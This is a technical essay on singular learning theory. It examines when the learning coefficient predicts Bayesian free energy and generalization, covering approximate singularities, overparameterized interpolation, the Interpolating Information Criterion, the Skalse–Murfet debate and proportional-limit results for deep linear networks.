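The mismatch with $\lambda$ can be large. With bounded inputs, $\lambda$ for the million-parameter ReLU network is at most 28 if the true function needs 5 hidden units, and up to about 505,500 if it needs all 2,000. Adding a component $g$ to the 5-unit function can cause this jump if $g$ uses the other 1,995 units, even if its mean square is only $10^{-6}$. At 60,000 samples, the extra term $n\|g\|^2$ is then 0.06.

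The free energy formula can describe this situation if we apply it separately to different regions of parameter space. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, an introductory post on singular learning theory, uses simple examples to show that the posterior can prefer parameters with a higher loss at finite $n$ if their learning coefficient is lower. Here the simple solution, which ignores $g$, has an excess loss of $\frac12\|g\|^2$. The posterior prefers the exact solution only when $\frac12n\|g\|^2$ exceeds $\log n$ times the difference between the two learning coefficients, which happens at about $3\times10^{13}$ samples. This estimate uses only the leading terms, and solutions that learn part of $g$ would probably replace the simple one earlier.

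### True functions near a singularity

Watanabe and Shun-ichi Amari noted that in practice the true distribution is often close to a singularity but seldom exactly on it. In *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003), they let the true function approach the singularity as $n$ grows, so that its divergence from the singularity is proportional to $1/n$. At this distance, the data give partial evidence that the true function is not the singular one, however large $n$ is.

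*The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* analyzes a small network that computes $a\sum_j b_je_j(x)$, with one scalar $a$, $N$ weights $b_j$ and uncorrelated functions $e_j$ of mean square 1. Only the $N$ products $w_j = ab_j$ affect the output, and fitting them directly gives a regular model with excess test loss $N/(2n)$. The factorized network is singular where the function is zero, and its excess test loss there is $1/(2n)$ for any $N$.

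Let $r$ be $\sqrt n$ times the root mean square of the true function. The excess test loss is $c(r)/n$ to leading order, where $c(r)$ starts at 1/2 for $r = 0$ and, for large $r$, approaches the regular value:

$$c(r) \approx \frac N2 - \frac{(N-1)(N-3)}{2r^2} .$$

Watanabe and Amari write $\lambda$ for twice this coefficient. The singularity does not always improve prediction. With $N = 2$, the factorized network predicts worse than the regular model when $r$ exceeds 2.8, and with $N = 3$, it predicts worse when $r$ is between 3.8 and 6.8. They report that it always predicts better when $N \geq 4$. The conference paper supports this with the expansion above and numerical curves for $N$ up to 6.

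The prior explains the pattern. If $a$ and $b$ have smooth priors, and the prior on $b$ depends only on its length, then for small $w$ the length of $w = ab$ is spread evenly over its range. In $N$ dimensions this corresponds to a density proportional to $|w|^{-(N-1)}$, which pulls estimates towards zero. This resembles the James–Stein estimator, which reduces the average error of three or more estimated means by moving them all towards a common point. A standard expansion of the error with this density reproduces the formula for $c(r)$. Nakajima and Watanabe (2005) showed in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in an Empirical Bayes Approach* that an approximate Bayesian method for three-layer linear networks is asymptotically equivalent to a form of James–Stein shrinkage.

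For a fixed true function, $r$ grows with $n$. If the function has a root mean square of 0.01, then $r = 0.01\sqrt n$. A network with $N = 6$ then has a coefficient near 1/2 when $n$ is far below 10,000 and about 2.9 when $n$ is a million. With $N = 2$, the singularity starts to harm predictions when $n$ reaches about 78,000.

Watanabe and Amari also found that selecting a model by free energy can give the worse predictor. For any fixed $r$ and large enough $n$, the free energy favours the model that always outputs zero, because the factorized network's penalty grows like $\frac12\log n$ while its improvement in fit stays bounded. With $N = 6$ and $r = 10$, the zero model has an excess test loss of $50/n$, compared with about $2.9/n$ for the factorized network. With a prior of ordinary width, however, this happens only when $n$ exceeds $10^{30}$, far beyond practical sample sizes.

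### A matrix with no gap

In these examples, one small quantity separates a range of $n$ where the model looks singular from a range where it looks regular. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that realistic networks lack such a separation. His main example is a linear network that learns a target matrix as a product of two matrices. The relevant properties of the target are its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. The number of nonzero singular values is its rank.

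If all singular values after the $i_0$-th are exactly zero, the singular prediction applies once $n$ is much larger than $1/s_{i_0}^2$. If the later values are only small, one could still choose a cutoff $i_0$ and treat them as zero. This requires $n$ to be large enough to detect $s_{i_0}$ clearly but too small to detect $s_{i_0+1}$. But Vaintrob reports that most singular values of trained weight matrices roughly follow a power law $s_i = i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5, so neighbouring values are nearly equal. He concludes that no cutoff gives the right free energy, even to first order, but omits the calculation.

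A simplified case can be worked out by hand. Take a target matrix made of 10,000 separate blocks, each a row of three numbers. The network represents each block as a scalar times a row vector, which is Watanabe and Amari's model with $N = 3$. Each sample is a copy of the whole matrix with unit noise on every entry, and the prior is theirs, wide enough that its edges do not matter. A block has one singular value, $s_i$. Without sampling noise, the integral over its parameters has a closed form, and its contribution to the effective coefficient is

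$$1 + u - \frac{\sqrt u}{2D(\sqrt u)}, \qquad u = \tfrac12ns_i^2, \qquad D(x) = e^{-x^2}\int_0^xe^{t^2}dt .$$

This rises from 1/2 for an undetectable block to about 1.7, then settles at 3/2. A cutoff at $i_0$ therefore predicts a constant coefficient of $5{,}000 + i_0$. The table compares a power law with $\alpha = 0.5$ to a target with a gap between 100 singular values of 1 and the rest, which are 0.001.

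| $n$ | $\lambda(n)$, power law | matching cutoff $i_0$ | $\lambda(n)$, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,030 | 30 | 5,120 |
| 100 | 5,220 | 220 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 6,410 | 1,410 | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 11,600 | 6,600 | 5,130 |
| 100,000 | 15,800 | none | 5,430 |

With a gap, the coefficient changes by less than 1% between 100 and 10,000 samples, and a cutoff at 100 predicts it well even though the target has full rank. With the power law, the coefficient more than doubles over the same range, and a cutoff chosen to match it at one $n$ fails at ten times that $n$. At 1,000 samples, $ns_i^2$ lies between 0.1 and 10 for blocks 100 to 10,000, so 99% of the blocks are neither clearly detectable nor clearly negligible.

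This supports Vaintrob's argument, though his claim that the cutoff assumptions "completely fail" is too strong for this case. Treating every block as zero predicts 5,000, which is within 5% of the correct value up to 100 samples. The cutoff cannot predict the part above 5,000, which comes from learning the target and grows almost in proportion to $n$. The regular model with curvatures $1/i^2$ had a similar steady climb, so the spread of scales causes it, whether or not the model is singular. The blocks learn independently, unlike the singular directions of a full matrix factorization, which interact.

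### Are approximate singularities useful?

Vaintrob concludes from the fragility of $\lambda$ that loss functions with a nontrivial singularity form a set of measure zero among all loss functions, so almost any imperfection removes the singularity. His examples of imperfections include the error when a network approximates a polynomial with sigmoids, and limited numerical precision. He expects the true infinite-data coefficient to be close to that of a regular model, with small corrections for symmetries of the architecture.

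Levine, by contrast, describes the degeneracy behind a small $\lambda$ as largely structural, meaning it comes from directions along which the model's predictions do not change. Directions created by the architecture remain when the data change. How much they reduce $\lambda$ varies with the architecture. In the two-layer linear network with 1,000 hidden units, they account for the whole reduction, since $\lambda$ is 50 for every linear target. Vaintrob's description fits the large ReLU network better, because the reduction there depends almost entirely on the true function being simple.

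But a fragile singularity can still determine what happens at the sample sizes people use, as the gap column shows. Chen and Murfet (2025) develop this view for language models in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They decompose the probabilities of one piece of text following another into patterns, or modes, ranked by singular value, and drop the weakest to obtain an "effective" distribution. They prove that sampling-based estimates of $\lambda$ are nearly the same for the true and the effective distribution if the model's loss and its gradients barely depend on the dropped modes. Raising the inverse temperature $\beta$ makes the estimates sensitive to weaker modes, so they compare it to a resolution dial.

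Their theorem requires the loss curvature to stay below $\gamma/(n\beta)$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of a spring-like force that holds the sampler near the trained parameters. With the settings they use for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, this limit is 30. They found no curvature measurements for large language models, but cite a largest curvature of 150 for a small image network. Halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$, as they suggest, raises the limit to 120. Under this condition, the spring is also stiffer than the loss in every direction. For a quadratic loss, each direction then adds less than 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2, so where the theorem applies, the estimate undercounts even clearly detectable directions.

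The two views predict different curves for $\lambda(n)$ over a wide range of $n$, or for the corresponding estimates over a range of $n\beta$. If an approximate singularity governs a network, the curve should have a flat stretch whose height matches a coefficient calculated from a simplified model, then rise when the details that model omits become detectable. If the scales are spread out as in the power law, the curve should rise without a flat stretch. Vaintrob believes that measured estimates do not level off as the theory predicts, but his post includes no curves.

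Estimated and theoretical coefficients agree in deep linear networks, but the theoretical values assume a target of exact rank, so this agreement does not show what happens when the degeneracy is only approximate. Repeating the experiment in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) with a target whose singular values follow a power law, at several values of $n\beta$, would test whether the estimates increase as the block calculation predicts.

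## What changes when parameters outnumber data points?

The complexity term $A(n)$ is defined using the population loss, whereas the posterior depends on the data only through the training loss. Watanabe's proof shows that, for a fixed network and enough samples, this difference adds at most a bounded random term to the free energy. The proof requires that the network cannot fit arbitrary labels, but a network with more parameters than samples usually can.

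### Where the proof loses its footing

Sampling noise enters the proof through $nK_n(w) = nK(w) - \sqrt{nK(w)}\,\xi_n(w)$. If the model is fixed, the largest value $M$ of $|\xi_n|$ over all parameters stays bounded as $n$ grows. Wherever $nK(w)$ exceeds $4M^2$, the noise term is smaller than half of $nK(w)$, so the posterior weight $e^{-nK_n(w)}$ is at most $e^{-nK(w)/2}$. This confines the posterior to parameters with $K$ of order $1/n$, where the volume law applies.

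Now suppose that the network can represent the true function, that the labels contain unit-variance noise, and that some parameter $w$ fits all $n$ labels exactly. The squared error of $w$ on the training samples is zero, whereas the best parameter $w_0$ misses each label by its noise. So $nK_n(w)$ is about $-n/2$, and solving for $\xi_n$ gives

$$\xi_n(w) \approx \sqrt n\left(\sqrt{K(w)} + \frac1{2\sqrt{K(w)}}\right) \ge \sqrt{2n} .$$

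At 60,000 samples, $M$ is at least 346, compared with a typical size of about 1.4 at a parameter chosen near the best one before seeing the data. Because $M$ now grows like $\sqrt n$, the condition $nK > 4M^2$ excludes only parameters with $K$ above 8. Parameters with a large population loss can therefore still have a low training loss.

In the earlier regression with 200 input variables and 100 samples, the data don't constrain the weights in the 100 directions perpendicular to every training input. Moving the weights along these directions from an exact fit keeps the training loss at zero, but the population loss grows without limit. The set of weights with zero training error is therefore much larger than the set that minimizes the population loss, and most choices of weights in the larger set predict badly.

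Bad interpolators can exist without the posterior favouring them. An exact fit has a likelihood about $e^{n/2}$ times that of $w_0$, but the posterior also weights parameters by prior volume. If the parameters that nearly interpolate have a prior volume more than $e^{n/2}$ times smaller than that of the parameters near the truth, their contribution remains negligible. Whether the posterior favours them therefore depends on prior volumes at a finite scale, which $\lambda$ alone does not determine.

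### Two limits that do not commute

A tempered posterior multiplies the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature $\beta$, so at high $\beta$ it concentrates on the parameters with the lowest training loss. Raising $\beta$ with the data fixed and adding data with $\beta$ fixed both narrow the posterior, but with different exponents.

With the data fixed, the relevant volume is that of the parameters whose training loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. If the gradients of a one-output network's $n$ predictions with respect to the parameters are linearly independent at an interpolating point, then by the implicit function theorem the $n$ prediction errors can serve as $n$ of the $d$ local coordinates there. In these coordinates the training loss is a sum of $n$ squares and does not depend on the other $d-n$ coordinates. The volume therefore shrinks like $\varepsilon^{n/2}$, and the learning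 coefficient of the training loss is $n/2$.

With noisy labels, the gradients are almost certain to be independent at every interpolating parameter, because Sard's theorem implies this for a smooth network and almost every vector of labels. Labels without noise can be an exception. In Graziani's two-parameter example $f(x) = ba^rx^r$, a single sample whose label is exactly zero gives a coefficient of only $1/(2r)$.

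When $\beta$ is fixed and $n$ goes to infinity, the exponent is $\lambda$, a property of the population loss. For the million-parameter ReLU network with a 5-unit true function and bounded inputs, $\lambda$ is at most 28. If the same network interpolates 60,000 noisy labels, the coefficient of its training loss is 30,000, which is half the number of labels and doesn't depend on the architecture or the true function.

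Furman and Lau note that in singular models the training loss fluctuates around the population loss in a complicated way that changes with each draw of the data. A sampler run on a fixed data set can only explore the training loss. For a network that interpolates noisy labels, the measured slope must approach $n/2$ as $\beta$ grows, however small $\lambda$ is.

### Regression with more coefficients than data

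Bayesian linear regression has an exact free energy for every $n$ and $d$. Let the rows of the $n \times d$ matrix $X$ be the inputs, let $y$ be the labels with unit-variance noise, and give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\tau$. The predictions $Xw$ are then Gaussian with covariance $\tau XX^{\mathsf T}$, the noise adds the identity matrix, and so

$$F_n = \frac n2\log 2\pi + \frac12\log\det\bigl(I + \tau XX^{\mathsf T}\bigr) + \frac12\,y^{\mathsf T}\bigl(I + \tau XX^{\mathsf T}\bigr)^{-1}y .$$

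If the true weights come from the prior, the last term averages $n/2$, and the expected excess $\mathbb E[F_n] - nS$ is half the expected log-determinant.

The table uses 10,000 independent inputs with unit variance and a prior variance of $1/10{,}000$, so that signal and noise are equally strong. It compares two approximations with the exact excess, calculated with the standard large-matrix formula for random inputs. The first approximation replaces the training loss with the population loss, which gives $A(n) = \frac d2\log(1+n/d)$. The second is Watanabe's leading term with $\lambda = d/2 = 5{,}000$.

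| $n$ | exact excess | $A(n)$, from population loss | $\lambda\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 50 | 23,026 |
| 1,000 | 340 | 477 | 34,539 |
| 10,000 | 2,902 | 3,466 | 46,052 |
| 100,000 | 11,778 | 11,990 | 57,565 |
| $10^6$ | 23,051 | 23,076 | 69,078 |

$A(n)$ is about 40% too large when $n$ is far below $d$, 19% too large at $n = d$, and off by 2% at $n = 10d$. So using the population loss causes a moderate error here, and the power law causes most of the error in the last column.

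Part of that error is the constant term, which reflects the narrow prior, so growth rates are a fairer comparison. From 100,000 to a million samples, the exact excess increases by 11,273 and $\lambda\log n$ by 11,513. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the exact excess increases by only 306, while $\lambda\log n$ again increases by 11,513. The exact excess is nearly proportional to $n$ there, at about 0.35 per sample. A forecaster who ignored the inputs would lose the same amount, $\frac12\log 2$. The model does little better because random inputs in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so one sample barely helps the model predict another.

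*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that at finite data the errors of the approximation may be exponentially large in the number of parameters. This holds for the marginal likelihood, since the error in its logarithm here is of order $d$. But $d > n$ does not force the free energy to grow in proportion to $n$, because the growth depends on the eigenvalues of $XX^{\mathsf T}$. If 10 of the 10,000 inputs carried almost all the variance, the expected excess would grow like $5\log n$ long before $n$ reached $d$.

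With noise of variance $1/\beta$, the identity matrix in the formula becomes $I/\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, this term becomes negligible next to the $n$ eigenvalues of $\tau XX^{\mathsf T}$, and the unnormalized integral over the weights shrinks like $\beta^{-n/2}$. The likelihood's normalizing constant grows like $\beta^{n/2}$ and cancels this factor exactly. So the free energy of an interpolating model has a finite limit at zero temperature, and one can use it to compare interpolating models.

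### The Interpolating Information Criterion

*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) extends this calculation to nonlinear networks. It starts from a change of variables called Bayesian duality. For a network with one output and $d > n$, let $F(w)$ be the vector of its $n$ predictions on the training inputs. When $w$ is drawn from the prior, $F(w)$ is a random point in $n$ dimensions with some density $\varphi^*$. A model that treats these $n$ predictions as its parameters, with $\varphi^*$ as their prior, assigns the same marginal likelihood to the data as the original network. This model has as many parameters as samples, however large $d$ is.

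At zero temperature the free energy of the dual model is simply $-\log\varphi^*(y)$, so a network does well if its prior often produces predictions that match the labels. To compute $\varphi^*(y)$ one has to integrate over all interpolating parameters:

$$\varphi^*(y) = \int_{F(w)=y}\frac{\varphi(w)}{\sqrt{\det J(w)}}\,dw ,$$

where $J(w)$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the gradients of the $n$ predictions, and $dw$ measures volume within the interpolating set. In deep learning $J$ is called the neural tangent kernel matrix.

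This integral is intractable for most networks. Hodgkinson and colleagues therefore sharpen the prior to $\varphi^{1/\tau}$, suitably normalized, and let $\tau$ go to zero, which concentrates the integral around $w^*$, the interpolating parameter with the highest prior density. The order matters. Taking the likelihood's temperature to zero before $\tau$ leads to $w^*$, while lowering both at the same rate leads to the usual compromise between fit and prior. If $w_p$ is the peak of the prior and $\Delta = \log[\varphi(w_p)/\varphi(w^*)]$, the result is

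$$F \approx \frac\Delta\tau + \frac n2\log(2\pi\tau) + \frac12\log\det J(w^*) + \frac12\log\mathcal K .$$

(The paper prints $\pi\tau$ for $2\pi\tau$, which does not affect the criterion.) The best $\tau$ is $2\Delta/n$. Inserting it, multiplying by $2/n$ and dropping constants gives the Interpolating Information Criterion, for which lower values are better:

$$\mathrm{IIC} = \log\Delta + \frac1n\log\det J(w^*) + \frac1n\log\mathcal K - \log n .$$

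The first term penalizes a network if it can fit the data only with parameters that have low prior probability. BIC can omit the prior because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. Here, all parameters that interpolate the data have the same likelihood, so only the prior distinguishes between them.

The second term measures sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises away from the interpolating set. Up to a common factor, $J$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian of the training loss. When $d > n$, the Hessian's determinant is zero, but $\det J$ remains usable.

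$\mathcal K$ compares how strongly the negative log prior curves along the interpolating set at $w^*$ with how it curves in the whole space at $w_p$. It equals 1 for linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and the criterion reduces to

$$\mathrm{IIC} = 2\log\|X^+y\| + \frac1n\log\det(XX^{\mathsf T}) - \log n ,$$

where $X^+y$ is the exact fit with the smallest weights. Doubling all the inputs halves these weights, and the changes in the first two terms cancel. Neither the size of the weights nor the sharpness is a meaningful measure of quality by itself.

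$\lambda$ does not appear in the criterion, and $d$ appears only through $J$ and $\mathcal K$. With noisy labels, the degenerate points that make $\lambda$ small almost never interpolate the data, and they influence the result only through the prior density of the predictions.

When the labels are pure noise and the inputs are independent Gaussians, the criterion and the test error can be worked out by hand. With $c = n/d$ and large $n$, the criterion tends to $-1 - \frac1c\log(1-c)$, and the test error of the smallest-weight fit, relative to the noise variance, tends to $1/(1-c)$. At 1.25 inputs per sample, the criterion is 1.01 and the relative test error is 5. At two inputs per sample they are 0.39 and 2, and at ten they are 0.05 and 1.11. The criterion ranks these models correctly, but because it compares only models that interpolate, it can't show that always predicting zero, with a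 relative error of 1, would do better than all of them.

Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits with random Fourier features, which are fixed random waves whose coefficients are the only trained parameters. They averaged over 100 repetitions, using random subsamples of 1,000 images. As the number of features increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak where features and samples were about equally numerous, and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. After they excluded the region around the peak, BIC below the peak and the IIC above it together reproduced this pattern. They call this a litmus test, and it is a reasonable one, but the model is linear in its parameters, and the paper has no experiment with a trained deep network.

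The criterion of Hodgkinson and colleagues has two limitations for such networks. It is asymptotic in $\tau$, though not, as they note, in $d$ and $n$. Its error terms vanish as $\tau$ goes to zero, but the criterion sets $\tau$ to $2\Delta/n$, which need not be small. The derivation also covers only losses that are minimized by matching the outputs exactly. This excludes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and they suggest a squared-error score as a substitute.

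### A guarantee on test loss, and later uses

Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, try to turn the criterion into a bound on the population loss $L$. For one output and squared error they state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as the temperature goes to zero and then $n$ to infinity,

$$2\,\mathbb E[L(w)] \le 1 + \log 2\pi + \mathrm{IIC} + P + \tfrac1n\log\delta^{-2} + \text{smaller terms},$$

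where the average is over the posterior and $P$ measures how much the training loss of the prior's favourite parameter varies between data sets.

This inequality cannot hold as printed. Its left side is never negative, but the IIC is a logarithm, and dividing all labels by 10 lowers it by 4.6. For pure-noise labels with variance 0.01 and two inputs per sample, the right side is about $-2$. The likely cause is that the bound omits a term from the standard inequality used to derive it, the divergence of the posterior from the prior. This divergence grows like $\frac n2\log(1/\gamma)$ as the temperature $\gamma$ goes to zero, because the posterior collapses onto a set with prior probability zero. The assumptions are also strict for networks, since the gradients must be independent at every parameter, and in a tanh network all gradients vanish when all weights are zero. The result is still useful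 as a list of quantities that ought to matter for interpolating models.

Later papers have mostly used parts of the IIC. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) compares it with BIC for linear models. The IIC balances the size of the fitted weights against sharpness, while BIC balances the likelihood against the number of parameters. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) uses the same approximations to derive a family of probability densities for the tangent kernel matrices of interpolating models.

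The sharpness term is hard to compute in practice. With several outputs, the matrix $J$ has one row per output per sample, so for 50,000 images and ten outputs it has 500,000 rows and takes about two terabytes to store. *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that estimates from a small subset of the data can be strongly biased, because the log-determinant is highly sensitive to small eigenvalues. It proposes using scaling laws for the kernel to extrapolate the log-determinant from a small fraction of the data.

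### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that generalization is puzzling only when the data are few relative to what the model can express, so a theory of the infinite-data limit does not address the puzzle. His example is a network with 500,000 parameters that trains on 50,000 MNIST images and generalizes well, whereas a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should not. With unlimited data, he argues, classical learning theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved model generalizes.

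His further argument is that a low $\lambda$ need not mean a simple function. He considers a polynomial of degree 4 whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters,

$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\cdots\theta_{10}x^3 + \theta_{11}\cdots\theta_{15}x^4 ,$$

and a single data point at $(1,1)$. Many polynomials pass through this point. Skalse claims that the solution with the lowest learning coefficient is $x^4$, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the model therefore prefers complicated functions.

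This example does not work. The derivative of $f(1)$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is always 1, so the coefficient of the training loss is $n/2 = \frac12$ at every solution. With unlimited data, each of the polynomial's five coefficients contributes $\frac12$ to $\lambda$, whether its true value is zero or not, so $\lambda$ is $\frac52$ for every polynomial in the family. Only the multiplicity varies. It is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for $x^4$, which favours the constant. After the single data point, an ordinary prior also favours the constant. The product of five standard Gaussian weights is typically around 0.04 in size, so few parameters drawn from such a prior give $x^4$ a coefficient near 1.

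The general claim survives because some models behave as Skalse describes. For example, in the model $f(x) = \theta + (1+u^3)x^4$, the coefficient $\lambda$ is $\frac23$ if the true function is $x^4$ and 1 if it is constant. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, accepted the general claim without settling which solution of the original example has the lower coefficient. He replied that $\lambda$ measures the complexity of representing a function within a particular model, not the simplicity of the function itself. The example of very high-degree polynomials is also weaker than it looks because, as another commenter pointed out, many polynomial regression tasks show double descent, so adding higher powers keeps improving the test loss.

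Skalse also claimed that the theory ignores the prior and the map from parameters to functions. Foré objected in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that $\lambda$ is a function of the prior, this map and the data distribution. He added that Watanabe's $\lambda/n$ result does not address finite-sample generalization. Foré is right about the definition, but the leading terms of the free energy formula depend very little on the prior. Murfet noted that the prior volume of a region of parameter space enters the formula only in the constant term. At small $n$ that term can exceed $\lambda\log n$, so Skalse's complaint about the prior is reasonable there.

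Skalse's explanation is that randomly drawn parameters are exponentially more likely to give simple functions than complex ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing at random from the parameters that fit the data. This is close to Bayesian duality, in which the free energy of an interpolating network is minus the log of the prior density of its predictions at the observed labels. Murfet, Hodgkinson's colleague, suggested that Hodgkinson's two papers might suit Skalse better than singular learning theory.

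Murfet divided the puzzle into two questions. One is how overparameterized models can generalize at all, given that BIC penalizes every parameter. He thinks that singular learning theory comes close to answering this, but he listed three unresolved points:

- whether the limit of infinite data is appropriate in practice;
- how the Bayesian test loss relates to that of networks trained by gradient descent;
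- whether conditions such as relatively finite variance hold in the cases of interest.

The other question is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Murfet agreed with Skalse that the theory does not answer this, but argued that Watanabe's theorems at least reduce it to the question of why networks have a low best loss, a low $\lambda$ and a low singular fluctuation. That reduction uses an expansion in $1/n$, so it depends on the first unresolved point.

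Murfet wrote that "the validity of asymptotics is an empirical question" that blackboard arguments could not settle. He reported that in experiments with small networks, the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at relatively small $n$. He left open whether it remains informative for language models at their actual data sizes.

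## What do theories predict in which parameters and data grow together?

Watanabe's theorem assumes a fixed network as the data grow. Other theories, most of them from statistical physics, use the proportional limit, in which the network and the data grow together at a constant ratio. Physicists treat a gas similarly. They let the number of particles and the volume go to infinity at constant density, and the energy then grows in proportion to the size of the system.

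The free energy of a network grows in the same way. Suppose that the excess test loss after $k$ samples depends only on the ratio of $k$ to the network's width $N$, through some function $e(k/N)$. The expected free energy is a sum of expected test losses, so

$$\mathbb E[F_n] - nS \approx \sum_{k<n} e(k/N) \approx N\int_0^{n/N} e(a)\,da .$$

Doubling both $n$ and $N$ doubles this complexity term. A term $\lambda\log n$ would rise by only $0.69\lambda$ if $\lambda$ were fixed, and would more than double if $\lambda$ doubled with $N$, because $\log n$ also increases. So $\lambda\log n$ has the wrong growth whether $\lambda$ is fixed or proportional to $N$. In the simplest case, linear regression with $d$ similar inputs, the complexity term was $\frac d2\log(1+n/d)$, which doubles when $n$ and $d$ both double because the logarithm depends only on their ratio.

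The size of a network can mean its width or its number of parameters, and in a fully connected network the number of parameters grows like the square of the width. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, sort the existing theories by which quantities grow together. The table adds Watanabe's limit to their classification. The depth stays fixed in the last three rows.

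| what grows | parameters and samples | behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ only | $n \gg d$ | Watanabe's formula |
| width only | $d \gg n$ | a linear model on fixed features |
| $n$ in proportion to width | $d$ of order $n^2$ | close to a linear model, with limited adaptation to the data |
| $n$ in proportion to width squared | $d$ of order $n$ | hidden units can learn the target's own features |

### Deep linear networks

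Two papers solve Bayesian regression with a one-output deep linear network. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, let $n$, the width $N$ and the input dimension $D$ go to infinity at fixed ratios, with a fixed number $L$ of hidden layers. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, derive an exact expression for the marginal likelihood at any depth, width and sample size with $n \le D$, using a family of special functions called Meijer G-functions, and then expand it for large systems. Both papers concentrate on labels without noise, where the posterior contains only networks that fit every label exactly.

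The form of the result follows from the prior. The network computes $\theta^{\mathsf T}x$, where $\theta$ is the product of all the weight matrices. Under this prior, the weights are independent Gaussians, each with variance equal to one over the number of units that feed its layer. The output weights then form a vector whose squared length $v_1$ is an average of $N$ squared standard Gaussians, so it is close to 1. Multiplying this vector by the next weight matrix gives another Gaussian vector, scaled by $\sqrt{v_1}$. Repeating this step down to the input gives $\theta$ as a Gaussian vector, with variance $1/D$ per entry, times $\sqrt{v_1v_2\cdots v_L}$.

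A deep linear network is therefore a linear regression whose prior variance is random, and depth and width matter only through the distribution of that variance. An average of $N$ squared Gaussians is near $v$ with probability of about $e^{-\frac N2(v-1-\log v)}$. Let $\theta_*$ be the shortest weight vector that fits the labels, and let $Q = \frac Dn\|\theta_*\|^2$. For inputs that point in random directions, $Q$ estimates the squared length of the true weight vector, which the prior expects to be 1. Apart from terms that depend only on the data, the free energy is

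$$F \approx \min_v\left\{\frac n2\left[\frac Q{v^L} + L\log v\right] + \frac{LN}2\bigl[v-1-\log v\bigr]\right\}.$$

The first bracket measures how well a regression with prior variance $v^L/D$ explains the labels. The second penalizes moving all $L$ factors from 1 to $v$. Both terms grow in proportion to the size of the system. In Hanin and Zlokapa's expansion, the error of this formula is of order $\log n$ or $\log N$, so logarithms like the leading complexity term in Watanabe's formula appear here only in the remainder.

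At the minimum,

$$v - 1 = \frac nN\left(\frac Q{v^L} - 1\right).$$

Li and Sompolinsky derive the same equation by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. If $N$ goes to infinity while $n$ stays fixed, $v$ stays at 1 and the data cannot change the scale of the network, whereas they can at a finite ratio $n/N$. In both cases the average prediction is the same at every depth and width, and only the uncertainty in directions perpendicular to the training inputs changes. The scale is the only number the network learns from the data beyond what linear regression learns.

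### One network, two complexity costs

The table shows how much larger the free energy is, according to the formula above, than that of a regression with the best possible prior variance. The settings are 20,000 inputs, 10,000 samples, hidden layers of width 10,000 and $Q = 4$, so the true weight vector is twice as long as the prior expects.

| hidden layers $L$ | parameters $d$ | cost above the best prior | $\lambda\log n$ |
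|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 8,069 | 92,103 |
| 1 | 200 million | 3,069 | 92,103 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 503 | 92,103 |
| 99 | 10 billion | 48 | 92,103 |

The learning coefficient is 10,000 in every row. As long as the true $\theta$ is not zero, changing the first weight matrix can move $\theta$ in all 20,000 directions, so $\lambda = D/2$ and $m = 1$ at any depth. The leading term of Watanabe's formula is therefore the same for all four networks, but their free energies differ by thousands in the proportional limit.

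The last column is also much too large as an estimate of $\mathbb E[F_n] - nS$. Suppose the labels have unit-variance noise, the inputs are independent with unit variance, and the true weight vector has squared length 1. The prior then has the right scale at every depth, and $\mathbb E[F_n] - nS$ is, to leading order, 3,168, the same as for plain regression. A forecaster who ignored the inputs would have an excess loss of 3,466, and $\lambda\log n$ is more than 26 times that. For the network with one hidden layer, $\frac d2\log n$ is 921 million.

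The mismatch is worse in a larger system. If the inputs, samples and width all double, the cost doubles to 6,336, and $\lambda\log n$ rises to 198,070.

Depth lowers the free energy in the first table because many layers can share the work of changing the scale. Hanin and Zlokapa find that when depth and sample size are both large, but small compared with the width, they matter only through the combination

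$$\frac{Ln}N = \frac{\text{depth}\times\text{samples}}{\text{width}},$$

which they call the effective depth of the posterior. In the example, a network with ten hidden layers of width 100,000 has the same effective depth as one with a single hidden layer of width 10,000. Its cost is 2,698, compared with 3,069. The two numbers differ because the smaller network is not wide enough for the rule to be exact.

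They prove that the evidence rises steadily with the effective depth, and they offer this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks. The reason is narrow, because they also show that a regression without hidden layers makes the same predictions if its prior variance is chosen from the data. If $Q = 1$, the prior already has the right scale, and adding depth does not raise the evidence to leading order.

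If $n$ grows in the same example while the single hidden layer stays at width 10,000, the penalty for the wrong scale rises from 3,069 and levels off at $\frac N2(Q-1-\log Q)$, or 8,069. The penalty is bounded in $n$, so it belongs to the $O_p(1)$ remainder in Watanabe's formula, but it is proportional to the width.

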